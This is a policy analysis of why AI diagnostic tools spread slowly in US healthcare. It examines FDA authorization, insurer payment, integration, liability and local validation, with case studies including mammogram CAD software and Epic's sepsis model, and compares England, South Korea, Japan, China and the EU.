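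They may, but the percentages can't show this without the number of people in each type of plan. If health maintenance organizations covered 12% of the adults in the database, their members would have used AI as often as everyone else. The Medicare figures also give some reason for doubt, because Manatt found similar rates of AI use in Medicare Advantage and traditional Medicare, even though Medicare Advantage plans often use networks and require approval in advance.

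## Are authorization and payment what hold adoption back?

The usual explanation for the slow spread of AI diagnostic tools is that developers can't sell a tool until the FDA authorizes it, and clinics lose money on it until insurers pay. Abramoff, Dai and Zou (2024) make the best case for the part about payment in *Scaling Adoption of Medical AI*. They argue that no tool can reach large numbers of patients without a lasting source of payment, however good its evidence. Their example is Pear Therapeutics, which made software for treating patients. Pear had FDA authorizations, distribution partners and evidence that patients did better, but it could not get insurers to pay and filed for bankruptcy in 2023.

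Michael Abramoff has an interest in the answer, since he lists Digital Diagnostics, the maker of the LumineticsCore eye test, among his affiliations. So does AdvaMed, the device makers' association, which supports a Senate bill to create a predictable payment route for AI devices, according to AuntMinnie's *Senators introduce medical AI reimbursement bill*. But Changaris and Niameh report that health systems, which buy the tools, also consistently name the lack of direct payment as a key barrier, even where insurers accept that a tool is useful.

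The FDA has authorized more than 1,600 AI devices, so a lack of authorization can't be the reason that clinics don't use them. It can only explain why other tools are missing from the market.

If authorization and payment hold adoption back, use of a tool should rise sharply when it gets a billing code or a price. Tools that insurers pay for separately should spread faster than tools they don't, and software that needs neither authorization nor separate payment should spread fastest.

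### Does use rise when payment begins?

A striking example is computer-aided detection software for mammograms, which predates today's AI. The FDA approved the first such software in 1998, and in 2001 Medicare began paying radiologists about $7 more for a screening mammogram if they used it. By 2010, they were using it on about 74% of American mammograms, according to Mousa's *AI isn't replacing radiologists*.

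Researchers who examined 430,000 mammograms from 43 clinics found that the seven clinics that adopted the software did 20% more biopsies but detected no more cancer. A small fee can apparently spread a tool across the country, whether or not it helps patients. Medicare ended the extra payment in 2018.

The evidence for newer tools is less clear. Abramoff and colleagues note that claims for the eye test began rising immediately after Medicare set a national price. Digital Diagnostics says customers had been reluctant to invest before then. Yet the test remained rare: scaling up the count by Wu and colleagues gives about 38,000 tests nationally by mid-2023, while tens of millions of people in the US have diabetes.

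Claims data miss some of these tests. Abramoff and colleagues report that many providers don't bill for the test and instead use it to improve their scores on quality measures that affect their pay. One California clinic told Abramoff that this could earn up to ten times the test's fee per patient. These clinics still have a financial reason to use the test, but it doesn't come from the billing code.

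A rise in use after a code is introduced is also weak evidence that the code caused it. Claims data can't record a service before it has a code, so use always appears to begin with the code. Permanent codes go to services that many doctors already perform, so use is often growing before the code is introduced. Companies also time their marketing to coincide with payment changes, as Heartflow did when insurers began to cover its plaque analysis. Developers' logs would be a better test because they record every scan the software analyses.

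Radiologists' Medicare billing doesn't fit this explanation well. The number of AI services they billed grew about 35-fold between 2018 and 2023, although Medicare refused to pay for roughly 70% of them in both of those years. Morton reports that radiologists received $8 million over the whole period and missed out on $16.4 million. The prospect of payment seems to have mattered more than reliable payment, perhaps because radiologists expected the refusals to stop or because their hospitals received a separate payment for the same analysis.

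### Do paid tools spread faster than unpaid ones?

Medicare's add-on payment for Viz.ai's stroke software ran only from 2020 to 2022, according to *To pay or not to pay for artificial intelligence applications in radiology*. *Current State of Artificial Intelligence Adoption and Implementation in Neuroradiology Departments* (Wintermark, Allen and colleagues, 2026) later found that 81% of surveyed US departments used AI, mainly for stroke. This suggests that separate payment is not essential to keep hospitals interested in stroke software.

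Medicare paid for coronary blood-flow analysis, but only about 7% of acute-care hospitals had adopted it by 2022. Heartflow's free RoadMap program spread faster than its paid plaque analysis.

Other AI tools have also been adopted without extra payment. Doctors are paid the same for bedside ultrasound whether or not they use AI, yet use of AI is growing, according to Guttman (2026) in *AI in POCUS*. The review *Beyond diagnostic accuracy* reports that US hospitals generally absorb the cost of AI in colonoscopy, but it describes wide use as unlikely without payment.

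Tools with codes therefore don't consistently outgrow tools without them. Payment can still matter, because a tool with no separate payment can bring in income indirectly. A hospital that removes clots, for example, earns money when an alert brings it another stroke patient. The two groups of tools also differ in how much work they require from doctors. Developers seek a code when their software produces a new result that a doctor has to order, such as a blood-flow estimate. A program that runs automatically on scans a hospital already takes requires less work and may never need a code. The comparison can't separate the effect of the code from the effect of the extra work.

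### Software that drafts visit notes

The third prediction seems to come true. Ambient documentation software records the conversation between doctor and patient, with the patient's consent, and drafts a note for the doctor to check and sign. It spread without FDA authorization. Bergman, Patel and Shah (2025), in *Characterizing industry payments for FDA-approved AI medical devices*, found that none of the authorized AI devices used a large language model by mid-2025. The software also has no billing code among those that Zhang and colleagues used to identify AI services that insurers pay for.

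Richwine and colleagues report that 73% of US hospitals used such software by 2025, well above the share that used AI to help interpret images. The share using generative AI for any purpose rose from 32% in 2024 to 77% in 2025, faster than the adoption of electronic records when the government was paying hospitals to adopt them.

But the comparison is unfair because note-drafting software saves the buyer time. A review, *Emergency Department-Centered Digital Health Transformation*, cites a study in which clinicians spent 13.4 fewer minutes on patient records for every eight hours of scheduled patients and saw 0.49 more patients a week. At Intermountain Health in Utah, regular users spent 27% less time on notes per appointment, according to AHA's *6 Health Systems Enhancing Care Delivery with Ambient AI Scribes* (2026). *Accelerating ambient AI scribe enterprise-scale deployment*, which describes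 the Cleveland Clinic's experience, attributes the rapid uptake mainly to clinicians wanting relief from paperwork.

The extra visits also bring in money. If a doctor works 46 weeks a year and a visit earns $100, 0.49 more visits a week are worth about $2,250 a year. Although the software has no billing code of its own, fee-for-service pays for it indirectly through these billable visits.

Adoption was higher among hospitals with greater need and more money. *Ambient AI Tool Adoption in US Hospitals and Associated Factors* (2026) covers hospitals that use Epic, the largest US supplier of electronic patient records. After adjustment for other characteristics, 73% of the busiest quarter of hospitals had adopted ambient AI tools, compared with 62% of the least busy quarter. Adoption was 68% in the most profitable quarter and 58% in the least profitable.

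A closer comparison is software that drafts radiology reports from the scan. It also uses generative AI to produce a draft for a doctor to sign and is meant to save the doctor time, but the FDA regulates it and had not cleared any such product by late 2026. Authorization probably is holding back adoption of this software. The FDA has a reason to review it, though, because a radiologist can check a drafted report only by reading the scan, whereas a doctor can easily spot a mistake in the note from a conversation they took part in.

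### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is an extreme reaction to infection that damages the organs and often kills. Doctors can treat it better if they recognize it early, but the early signs are ambiguous. In 2018 Epic released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis from hospital records. Hundreds of hospitals began to use it, even though it had neither FDA authorization nor a billing code. Unlike note-drafting software, it also created more work for staff, who had to respond to its alerts.

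Hospitals still had good reasons to use it, because it was available in their existing record system and federal agencies judge hospitals partly on sepsis. This makes it a better test than note-drafting software, and it supports the idea that diagnostic software can spread quickly without review or payment.

Epic's sepsis model was less accurate than the company reported. Epic gave an area under the curve of 0.76 to 0.83, which is the chance that the model scores a patient who develops sepsis higher than one who doesn't, so 0.5 is no better than chance. Malcom reports in *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that University of Michigan researchers got 0.63 when they tested the model on almost 40,000 hospital stays. The model raised an alert for nearly one in five patients, and only 12% of those patients had sepsis.

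Epic's calculation was correct, but the company had identified sepsis from billing records and counted its onset from the moment a doctor acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model therefore learned partly to predict what doctors had already noticed. The Michigan researchers used a definition closer to Medicare's and excluded scores from after a doctor had stepped in.

Michigan's result was not unusual. Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026) pooled results for 922,754 patients in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* and got 0.65, with individual hospitals ranging from 0.54 to 0.72. The model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis and more cancer patients, according to the University of Michigan IHPI's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*.

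In 2022, Epic released a new version of its sepsis model that each hospital can tune on its own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital encounters at four health systems. It scored between 0.82 and 0.92 and beat the old version at all four. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using it, but more than 100 organizations still had the old one, four years after the Michigan study.

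The 2016 law that exempts some decision-support software from FDA review may not cover sepsis alerts. CITI Program, which trains people in research compliance, advises companies planning such alerts to assume the FDA will treat the alerts as devices. One competitor, Bayesian Health, received FDA clearance in April 2026. The table takes its results from the copy of the FDA record published by Innolitics (2026).

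| Model | Sepsis cases caught | Alerts that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| Epic, first version, at Michigan | 33% | 12% |
| Epic, second version, at four health systems | 60% | 13–26% |
| Bayesian Health | 79.4% | 11.7% |

The results come from different patients, and Wong and colleagues chose the 60% themselves to compare hospitals on equal terms. Bayesian Health's figure for correct alerts is also per flag, while the Epic figures are per patient. Even so, the cleared product caught more than twice as many cases as Epic's first version at Michigan, with a similar share of correct alerts. FDA review would probably have produced a public summary of how Epic tested its first model, and hospitals could have seen the weak definition of sepsis before they switched the model on. Review would not have guaranteed that the model worked at every hospital.

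### How many tests does a clinic need?

The amount a clinic needs to earn depends on how many patients it can test:

> Tests needed per year = yearly fixed cost ÷ (payment per test − cost per test)

Fixed costs are easy to underestimate. *A Review of the Clinical Applications of Artificial Intelligence in Abdominal Imaging* lists the subscription plus servers, connections to record and image systems, continued monitoring, and the time of project managers and IT staff.

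Suppose two family practices want to offer the AI eye test. The small one has 300 patients with diabetes and the large one has 1,500, and half of them take the test each year. Medicare's national payment for the test was $45.75 in 2023, according to Manatt. The other figures are illustrative. Each practice buys a $12,000 camera that lasts five years, which costs $2,400 a year, and spends $4,600 a year on support, training and maintenance, for a fixed cost of $7,000 a year. Each test costs another $28, made up of a $20 fee to the developer and $8 of staff time.

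| | Left from each test | Tests needed | Small clinic (150 tests) | Large clinic (750 tests) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insurers pay every claim | $17.75 | 395 | Loses $4,338 | Gains $6,313 |
| The clinic already has a camera | $17.75 | 260 | Loses $1,938 | Gains $8,713 |
| Insurers refuse a third of claims | $2.50 | 2,800 | Loses $6,625 | Loses $5,125 |
| Payment rises to $75 | $47.00 | 149 | Gains $50 | Gains $28,250 |

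Refused claims can turn even the large clinic's profit into a loss, because the clinic still has to pay for each test. If insurers refused more than about 39% of claims, the average payment would fall below $28, and the clinic would lose money no matter how many tests it ran. From 2018 to 2023, Medicare refused a larger share of radiologists' claims for AI services.

Raising the payment to $75 would just about cover the small clinic's costs, but it would also pay the large clinic $28,250 more than it needs. Helping small clinics pay for the camera would cost insurers less, although in this example it would not be enough by itself.

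### What buyers say

Surveyed buyers name cost most often as a barrier, but rarely as the only one. Among the breast radiologists surveyed by Nenow and colleagues, 71.5% named cost, 63.3% lack of trust and 62.0% the difficulty of connecting the software to their systems. The neuroradiology departments named cost, integration and limited evidence of benefit. The 43 health systems surveyed in Scottsdale Institute's *Study Reveals Rapid Adoption of Generative AI for Clinical Documentation* named immature tools, financial concerns and uncertainty about regulation.

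A market research group working with SIIM, a society for specialists in imaging software, surveyed 93 imaging sites. Cost was also the leading barrier there, but only 29% named it. The breast radiologists could choose several answers, which probably explains much of the difference.

A radiologist who cites cost as a barrier might mean that insurers should pay for the tool, or that the tool isn't worth its price. Ridley's *What's keeping radiologists from adopting AI?* reports that in a 2020 survey by the American College of Radiology, nearly three-quarters of those who weren't using AI had no plans to buy it, mostly because they were unconvinced of its benefits. A billing code would not have resolved those doubts. Cost is also a concern outside the American billing system. Staff at a Swedish hospital cited it in interviews for *Radiology Staff Experiences With Integrating Artificial Intelligence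 Into Radiology Practice*, along with a confusing market of hundreds of products and IT departments that blocked installation.

### Connecting the software

Most imaging tools answer one question about one kind of scan, so a radiologist would need dozens of them to get help with a whole day's work. Each needs a contract, a security check and a connection to the image archive. *Translating AI to the Bedside with Physician Buy-In* reviews surveys in which doctors complained of extra clicks, pop-up alerts and screens that would not advance until they responded.

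Hospitals that use Epic's record system were about 20 percentage points more likely to adopt predictive or generative AI than hospitals with other systems, even after Richwine and colleagues adjusted for size, finances and other characteristics. About 70% of hospitals used AI to predict risks for inpatients, which draws on data already in the record. Imaging tools lack this advantage because hospitals mostly get them from other suppliers. Integration with the record system may therefore explain some of the adoption gap that people usually attribute to payment, though integration also costs money, which better payment could cover.

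### Weaker results at new sites

Like the sepsis model, other tools can perform worse on data from new hospitals. Mousa reports drops of as much as 20 percentage points. Among models from 2024 whose makers reported the number of test sites, 38% had been tested at only one hospital.

A careful buyer therefore has to test the tool on its own patients. In *Radiologists’ Perspectives on AI Integration in Mammographic Breast Cancer Screening*, radiologists were most confident in AI tested on local data, with a rating of 9.3 out of 10. Local testing is sensible, but it adds another fixed cost, and a small hospital may have too few staff and cases to do it.

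Doctors can also trust a tool too much. In a 2004 study of the older mammogram software, specialists who saw its prompts found barely half of the cancers, while a group reading the same films without it found 68%. Many seemed to assume that a film with no marks was clear. Doctors therefore have some reason to hesitate before relying on a new tool.

### Liability

Experts told Medical Brief that in the United States a licensed physician has to approve the AI's findings, so the radiologist remains liable for mistakes. Software that makes the diagnosis by itself raises a harder liability problem, because one fault could harm many patients. Mousa notes that malpractice insurers often limit coverage to readings that a physician has reviewed, and that one, Berkley, sells policies with an "Absolute AI Exclusion". Digital Diagnostics addresses this by promising to compensate clinics for errors by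 its eye test, as long as they use it exactly as the FDA authorized.

Liability can't directly explain much of the present gap, since very few authorized tools work without a doctor. But it gives doctors a strong reason to check everything the software does, which uses up the time the software was supposed to save.

Doctors may also have a financial reason to resist autonomous tools. The physician Sharif Vakili told HFMA that a device takes some business away from doctors when it delivers care they would normally provide. Few doctors might prescribe such a device even if insurers paid generously for it.

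### When a doctor must still read every scan

Curtis Langlotz, a radiologist at Stanford, thinks the extra work of following up false alarms has slowed radiologists' adoption of some detection tools. The neuroradiology departments noticed little effect on their workload. In bedside ultrasound, almost half of clinicians say they would verify every AI finding before making a decision, according to *Artificial Intelligence in Point-of-Care Ultrasound*.

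The time that AI could save radiologists is also limited. A 2012 study at three hospitals found that radiologists spent only 36% of their time interpreting images, so software that cut this work by a quarter would free 9% of their day. Radiologists who work remotely and do little except read scans could save more.

Radiologists earned an average of $520,000 in 2025, or about $4.33 a minute if they worked 2,000 hours. Suppose a program costs $2 per scan and no insurer pays for it. If it saves a minute, the practice gains $2.33 on each scan and will probably buy it even without Medicare payment. If the radiologist takes as long as before, the practice loses $2, and if checking false alarms adds a minute, it loses $6.33.

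Payment therefore matters most for tools that help patients but save the buyer neither time nor money. For most clinics, the coronary analyses and the eye test are such tools, and missing or inadequate payment is probably a real obstacle to adopting them. Stroke alerts, sepsis scores and visit notes spread because hospitals had other reasons to want them. If doctors don't trust a tool, or it works badly on a hospital's own patients, a new fee would either change nothing or repeat what happened with mammogram software, which insurers paid for over many years even though it did not find more cancer.

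## Do countries with other rules adopt these tools sooner?

In the United States, a clinic has to arrange payment and installation at about the same time, so it is hard to tell which one slows adoption. Other countries divide these tasks differently. England has bought tools centrally and given them to its hospitals, South Korea lets hospitals charge patients directly, and China lets hospitals use the software but not charge extra for it.

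England got one tool into a larger share of hospitals than the United States did in roughly the same time. But after three years, more than half of England's hospital organizations were not using it, even though it was free.

### England: a recommendation, then money

England's National Health Service (NHS) is publicly funded, and organizations called trusts run its hospitals. Before the NHS adopts a new technology widely, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) often assesses whether its benefits justify its cost. A favourable assessment doesn't by itself give a hospital any money.

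NICE recommended Heartflow's coronary blood-flow analysis and estimated that it would save the NHS £9.1 million a year, mainly by preventing invasive tests. Use stayed low, which *Implementation of a national AI technology program on cardiovascular outcomes* (Fairbairn, Mullen and colleagues, 2025) attributes to the price, tight hospital budgets and doctors' unease about a "black box". NHS England then began paying for the analysis from a central fund.

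In March 2018 no NHS hospital had the analysis under this programme. Twelve months later 27 hospitals did, and after three years 54 of England's 124 acute trusts (44%) were using it. The median hospital started 4.7 months after it got funding, but many took up to 36 months to set up their computer systems and complete the data-protection checks for sending scans to an outside company.

The money clearly mattered, since the recommendation alone had achieved little. But the fund had no spending limit, so a lack of money for the software can't explain why 70 trusts still weren't using it.

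England's MedTech Funding Mandate also requires local health budgets to pay for some technologies. *To pay or not to pay for artificial intelligence applications in radiology* lists three conditions for coverage. NICE must have endorsed the technology, it must save money within three years, and it must not cost the NHS more than £20 million in any of the first three years. The mandate brings no extra funding, so local budgets must cover the cost before any savings arrive. The savings condition also excludes tools that improve patients' health at a modest extra cost.

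### Did the coronary analysis save tests?

Fairbairn and colleagues, some of whom work for Heartflow, compared patients who had a coronary CT scan before their hospital got the analysis with patients scanned afterward. They followed 90,553 patients at the first 27 hospitals for two years.

| Within two years of the scan | Before (35,688 patients) | After (54,865 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Invasive test of the arteries | 16.0% | 14.9% |
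| Invasive test that led to no procedure | 8.7% | 7.3% |
| Other heart tests per 1,000 patients | 189 | 167 |
| Procedure to open or bypass an artery | 7.3% | 7.6% |
| Heart attack | 1.2% | 1.3% |
| Death | 3.2% | 2.9% |

The risk of death was the same in both groups after the researchers adjusted for differences between them. The adjusted risk of a heart attack was 18% higher once the analysis was available, but the difference was not significant when they compared closely matched patients. The researchers suggest that the pandemic may explain the higher risk, because more of the later group's follow-up took place during it. The pandemic could also have affected the number of tests, and invasive tests were already becoming less common nationally. The reduction in tests is therefore harder to attribute to the software than it would be in a randomized trial.

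Doctors ordered the analysis for 7,863 patients, about 143 of every 1,000 scanned. Per 1,000 patients, there were about 11 fewer invasive tests and 23 fewer other tests, or roughly one invasive test and two other tests avoided for every 13 analyses. At Medicare's 2025 rate of $1,017, 13 analyses would cost about $13,200, probably more than the avoided tests would have cost. The NHS may have paid less than Medicare, but the price would have to be much lower for the savings from fewer tests to cover it.

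The randomized trial FORECAST had similar results. It assigned 1,400 people with chest pain either to standard care or to a CT scan with Heartflow's analysis where needed. According to *Fractional flow reserve derived from computed tomography coronary angiography*, 19% of the Heartflow group had an invasive test, compared with 25% under standard care. Heart care still cost £114 more per patient in the Heartflow group over nine months. The confidence interval ran from £112 less to £337 more, so the trial did not show that the analysis raises costs, but it also did not support NICE's forecast of savings.

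### A £21 million fund for chest imaging

In 2023, NHS England launched a £21 million fund for AI that reads chest X-rays and CT scans. The money went to 12 regional imaging networks covering 66 trusts, an average of about £318,000 per trust. In *Procurement and early deployment of artificial intelligence tools for chest diagnostics*, Ramsay, Crellin and colleagues (2025) followed ten of the networks as they chose and installed their software. They interviewed 51 people, observed 57 meetings and training sessions, and read 166 documents.

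| Step | Plan | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Networks sign contracts | November 2023 | March, May and September 2024 in the three networks studied most closely |
| First use on patients | December 2023 | May 2024 at the earliest sites |
| Software in use | – | 24 of 66 trusts by November 2024 and 43 by June 2025 |

A third of the trusts were still not using the software 18 months after the planned start. Several kinds of delay added up:

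- **Choosing a product.** Networks received between four and nine bids each, and some panel members doubted that they knew enough about AI to tell the bids apart. Sixteen companies bid to the networks studied, and only two won contracts.
- **Disputes.** Every network got queries from losing companies, and some companies began legal challenges.
- **Signing.** A network could choose a product but could not sign a contract for its trusts, so in some networks each trust had to do so itself.
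- **Connecting.** Trusts within one network often had different image archives, so engineers had to repeat the installation at each one.
- **Safety and privacy approval.** Each trust had its own forms and committees, and many could not accept another trust's paperwork.

Staff who already had full-time jobs did most of this work, which began in winter, when hospitals are busiest. Trusts with a dedicated project manager made better progress. In one network, the trusts had already moved to common computer systems and could set up the software together.

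These obstacles had little to do with the software's accuracy. A payment for each scan would not have removed them, but a larger budget that included project managers might have.

The trusts' plans for using the software also limited its benefits, because staff had to finish their own reading before looking at the AI's result. This protects patients from doctors who trust the software too much, but it means the software can't shorten the reading itself. It can still move urgent scans up the queue and catch findings that the reader missed. Because of the delays, Ramsay and colleagues could not measure the effect on patients or costs, which a later phase of the evaluation covers.

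### South Korea: a small fee or a large bill

South Korea has a single national health insurer, and since December 26, 2023 the government has set prices for approved AI tools that it classes as innovative. The maker of such a tool chooses between two arrangements, according to ISPOR's *Korea Health Policy Updates* (2023), from a society for health economics. Under partial coverage, the insurer pays part of a small fee. Otherwise the hospital can charge the patient the whole price, up to a limit, and has to report the charges so that the government can detect abuse. Lee (2024), who works for the device maker Medtronic in Korea, lists the amounts:

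| What the AI analyses | Covered fee | Highest uncovered charge |
|---|---|---|
| Tissue samples | 2,920–3,500 won | 29,200–87,600 won |
| CT, MRI and PET scans | 1,810–2,170 won | 18,100–54,300 won |
| Ultrasound and endoscopy | 1,180–1,420 won | 11,800–35,400 won |
| Other tests | 310–370 won | 3,100–9,300 won |

According to ISPOR (2023), the covered fees are about a tenth of what a specialist receives for interpreting the test, and the patient pays 90% of them. For a CT scan with the basic fee of 1,810 won ($1.39), the patient pays 1,629 won and the insurer pays 181 won, or about 14 cents. Hospitals get very little money to buy software, even though the insurer officially covers it.

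These prices give developers a strong reason to choose the uncovered route. JLK did so for its stroke software, which became the first such product in the country to get an uncovered price. The government allowed up to 54,300 won ($41.77) per analysis, 30 times the covered fee, according to Asia Business Daily's *JLK, Non-Covered Fee for Stroke AI Solution Set at '54,300 Won'*. JLK had originally set a price of 80,000 won. A stroke patient may need two or three more MRI scans after the first, so the bill could exceed 200,000 won if the hospital charges for analyzing each scan.

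Charging patients for uncovered tools lets developers get paid without proving anything to an insurer, but it makes access depend on what patients can afford. It also leaves seriously ill people to decide whether the software is worth buying.

Korea has also shortened the wait between approval and use. A new technology normally needs a separate assessment after the device regulator approves it, and the whole process could take up to 490 days. Since January 26, 2026, makers of certain devices can defer that assessment if they have strong clinical data, which can cut the process to as little as 80 days, according to the law firm Shin & Kim. Hospitals can then use the device for up to three years at the patient's expense while the assessment is pending. The rule covers 199 types of device, of which 113 are digital.

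When permission is temporary, a hospital has to decide whether to install a tool it may not be able to keep charging for. Hospitals could use Mediwhale's software, which estimates the risk of heart disease from retinal photographs, under an earlier version of this arrangement from June 2023 to May 2026, according to *Clinical Positioning and Implementation of a Deep-Learning Retinal Biomarker (Reti-CVD)*. A maker in this position has three years to collect evidence.

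Ryu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence-based Stroke Solutions to Enhance Essential Neurological Care*, argues that temporary status makes it hard for companies to keep improving and supplying their products. Ryu, who works for JLK, also complains that the insurer treats many AI tools as part of reading the scan and pays nothing extra for them. A fee tied to diagnosis does not account for the time that stroke software can save in transferring patients between hospitals.

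A study for the agency that reviews Korean insurance claims proposed permanent fees of about 1,000 to 16,000 won, depending on how useful the tool is. Patients would pay 50%, 80% or 90% of the fee, and a tool that failed later reviews could lose some or all of its payment, according to the consultancy MDREX. The study came out in July 2026, and its proposals are not yet rules.

Use in Korea is moderate. KoreaTechDesk, a trade news site, reports that 16 AI radiology technologies were in clinical use by October 2025 and that temporary listing had given about 200,000 patients access to innovative technologies. Asia Business Daily's *Half of Doctors Have Used Medical AI* (2026) describes an online survey from that month in which 47.7% of 2,125 doctors had used medical AI. Of those, 83.3% had used it to read images, or about 40% of all respondents. Doctors who had never used AI gave as their main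 reasons a lack of information (54.4%), a lack of access (48.2%) and doubts about reliability (37.6%). Many respondents also wanted clearer rules on liability.

### Japan: higher standards for payment than for approval

Japan's device regulator has a special office for medical software and has approved dozens of AI products. Public insurance decides separately whether to pay extra for using them. In 2023, it began paying about 3,400 yen (roughly $24) in connection with CXR-AID, a chest X-ray program sold by Fujifilm that uses an algorithm from the Korean company Lunit. According to Asia Business Daily's *Lunit AI Video Analysis Solution to Receive Insurance Coverage in Japan*, a Fujifilm manager expected the extra fees to spread to more hospitals and clinics, which implies that many could not yet claim them.

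Payment took longer to arrive for colonoscopy software. Japanese doctors had used AI to find polyps for some time before the public insurer announced an extra payment for one product, EndoBRAIN-EYE, in February 2024. *Implementation of Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy Practice in Japan* attributes slow adoption worldwide to the earlier lack of payment. It adds that payment is harder to get than approval because companies must present strong evidence of clinical benefit and cost-effectiveness. American companies face the same gap between FDA authorization and Medicare payment. The review predicts that the fee will greatly speed up adoption, but it was published too early to measure the effect.

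Japan can also pay a higher price for an improved device for a conditional period, according to *Coverage with Evidence Development Programs for Medical Technologies in Asia-Pacific Regions*. This gives the maker income while it collects more evidence. The arrangement was designed for physical devices, however, not software.

### China: approval without an extra charge

China's medical device regulator approves diagnostic AI, and the separate national authority that runs public health insurance guides the prices hospitals may charge. The insurance authority's price rules treat AI assistance as a way of performing a scan, so a hospital can use AI to help read the scan but can't charge extra for it.

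As with packaging in Medicare's outpatient system, the hospital gains only if the software saves more than it costs or lets the hospital scan more patients. The rule protects patients from the kind of bill Korean stroke patients can get, but it gives hospitals little reason to buy a tool that takes extra time to find more disease.

It is hard to tell from general figures on AI use how far diagnostic tools have spread in China, because hospitals there also use AI for administration and traditional Chinese medicine. *How Far Has AI Entered Chinese Hospitals?* (Kim, 2026) covers both uses alongside imaging.

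### Germany and the rest of the European Union

Germany has the best-known system for paying for digital health applications while evidence is still incomplete. Doctors can prescribe listed apps, and public insurers pay for them. An app that meets the basic requirements but lacks full proof of benefit can get a provisional listing, so its maker earns money while running a study.

That would suit many makers of AI diagnostic tools, but the fast track mainly covers apps that patients use themselves, for example to manage a long-term illness. A program that reads CT scans for a hospital isn't prescribed to patients. *Beyond diagnostic accuracy* notes that Germany's advanced routes for digital health rarely cover AI in endoscopy either.

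Hospital software is paid for through older routes. A hospital can seek a temporary add-on payment for a new method used on inpatients. For outpatients, the service needs a place in the national fee catalogue, which requires a favourable assessment by the committee that decides what public insurance covers. *To pay or not to pay* notes that the maker can't apply for either. Hospitals have to apply for the add-on payment and medical associations for the catalogue listing, so a small company first has to persuade one of them to apply.

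Screening may be an exception. Jens Vogel-Claussen, a radiologist at the Charité hospital in Berlin, said that German public insurance would cover AI in lung cancer screening from April 2026. His comment appears on the website of Coreline Soft, which sells lung-scan software and so has a commercial interest in that coverage.

In the European Union, a maker that obtains a CE mark, which certifies that a product meets EU safety and performance standards, can sell the product in every member country. *AI Revolution in Radiology, Radiation Oncology and Nuclear Medicine* counts 213 AI radiology applications with the mark. Each country sets its own payment rules, and many hospitals have to buy the software from their own budgets or research grants.

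In Romania, approval of an AI tool does not bring hospitals extra payment, because public insurance pays them a fixed amount per case, under a yearly ceiling, whichever tools they use. According to *Economic Factors Associated with AI Adoption in Oncology*, hospital purchasing there is also set up for one-time equipment purchases, while most AI is sold by subscription. Hospitals must pay the yearly fee from the same capped budget that pays for staff.

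The EU's AI Act, a general law on artificial intelligence, will add duties for systems classified as high-risk, including many medical devices. An amendment in July 2026 postponed these duties to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. The duties can't have slowed adoption directly so far, although some companies may have delayed products while waiting for the final rules.

### Payment, approval and installation

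Figures on use are hard to compare because each country counts something different. For example, *AI in radiology*, a letter comparing Taiwan with Europe, reports that more than 140 hospitals in Taiwan use AI on scans from government-supported lung cancer screening.

| Place | What was counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| England | Acute trusts using the coronary analysis after three years | 44% |
| England | Trusts in the chest imaging fund using the software by June 2025 | 65% |
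| South Korea | Surveyed doctors who had ever used medical AI, 2025 | 47.7% |
| Taiwan | Hospitals using AI on lung screening scans | More than 140 |
| United States | Hospitals using AI to help interpret images, 2025 | 55% |
| United States | Acute-care hospitals that billed Medicare for the coronary analysis, 2018–2022 | About 7% |

It is unclear from these numbers whether Korea is ahead of the United States. The coronary analysis allows a better comparison because England and Medicare both began paying for the same product in 2018. For the United States, 17%, the share among hospitals that already billed Medicare for the necessary heart scan, is a fairer figure than 7%. English trusts were still well ahead. They had no licence fee to recover and no claims to submit, and NICE had already made the CT scan the first test for many patients with chest pain.

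Some of England's lead comes from how hospitals were counted, since a trust can run several hospitals but counts as a user if only one of them uses the software. The share of trusts also doesn't measure how many patients benefited. At the first 27 hospitals, doctors ordered the analysis for about 14% of scans. Heartflow estimated that the US figure was about 19% in 2025, five years later and with a permanent billing code in place.

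Payment therefore seems to make a difference for tools that add a new analysis to a scan, but how much is paid and who pays matter as much as whether there is a fee. Korea's covered fee of $1.39 gives a hospital little reason to buy such a tool. Central funding worked better in England because hospitals did not have to predict how many patients they would test.

Installation time limits how quickly any payment can increase adoption. Although the software was already paid for, England's chest imaging fund took between 16 and 23 months from its launch to reach half of its trusts. That is longer than an American company usually waits for a temporary billing code. An American hospital that owns its computer systems and signs its own contracts might move faster than an English network, but would still have to do most of the same work. Part of that delay happens only once, because hospitals that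 have connected one program to their image archive can probably add a second more easily.

Differences in approval explain less, since every country here has authorized more tools than most of its hospitals use. Approval still affects which products a hospital can choose. Harrison.ai, for example, sells a much broader chest X-ray program abroad than in the United States. Saving labour can matter more than approval or payment, especially in countries like Sweden, where two radiologists normally read each mammogram.

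## How else could AI diagnosis be paid for, and what would each method encourage?

From 2001 to 2016, Medicare paid clinics extra for using computer-aided detection software on mammograms. The software spread widely but did not help clinics find more cancer. Medicare could have avoided this result by paying in other ways, though each of them also gives clinics some bad incentives.

### Fifteen years of paying for mammogram software

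Within three years of the FDA's first approval in 1998, about one in ten American mammography centres had bought the software. Congress then gave the others a financial incentive to buy it. HCFA's *Payment Revisions For Diagnostic and Screening Mammograms Performed With New Technologies* (2001), a memo from the agency now called CMS, sets out the new rule. Medicare's limit for a screening mammogram that year was $69.23. From April 1, 2001, the limit rose by $15, or 22%, if the clinic converted the film to a digital image and ran the software on it.

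Congress set this special rate for only nine months. From 2002, Medicare paid for screening mammograms through the Physician Fee Schedule, according to *The Medicare, Medicaid and SCHIP Benefits Improvement and Protection Act of 2000*, a summary of the law for device makers. Clinics kept billing for the software under separate codes on that schedule. Mousa puts the payment at about $7, while California Healthline's *Study* reported about $20 in 2007, when a system cost between $50,000 and $175,000. At $20 per mammogram, a clinic recovered the purchase price after 2,500 to 8,750 mammograms.

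*How widely is computer-aided detection used in screening and diagnostic mammography?* (2010) counted the software's codes in traditional Medicare claims:

| Medicare mammograms | 2004 | 2008 |
|---|---|---|
| Screening | 5,728,419 | 5,827,326 |
| Screening, with the software | 2,257,434 (39%) | 4,305,595 (74%) |
| Diagnostic | 1,835,700 | 1,682,026 |
| Diagnostic, with the software | 360,483 (20%) | 845,461 (50%) |

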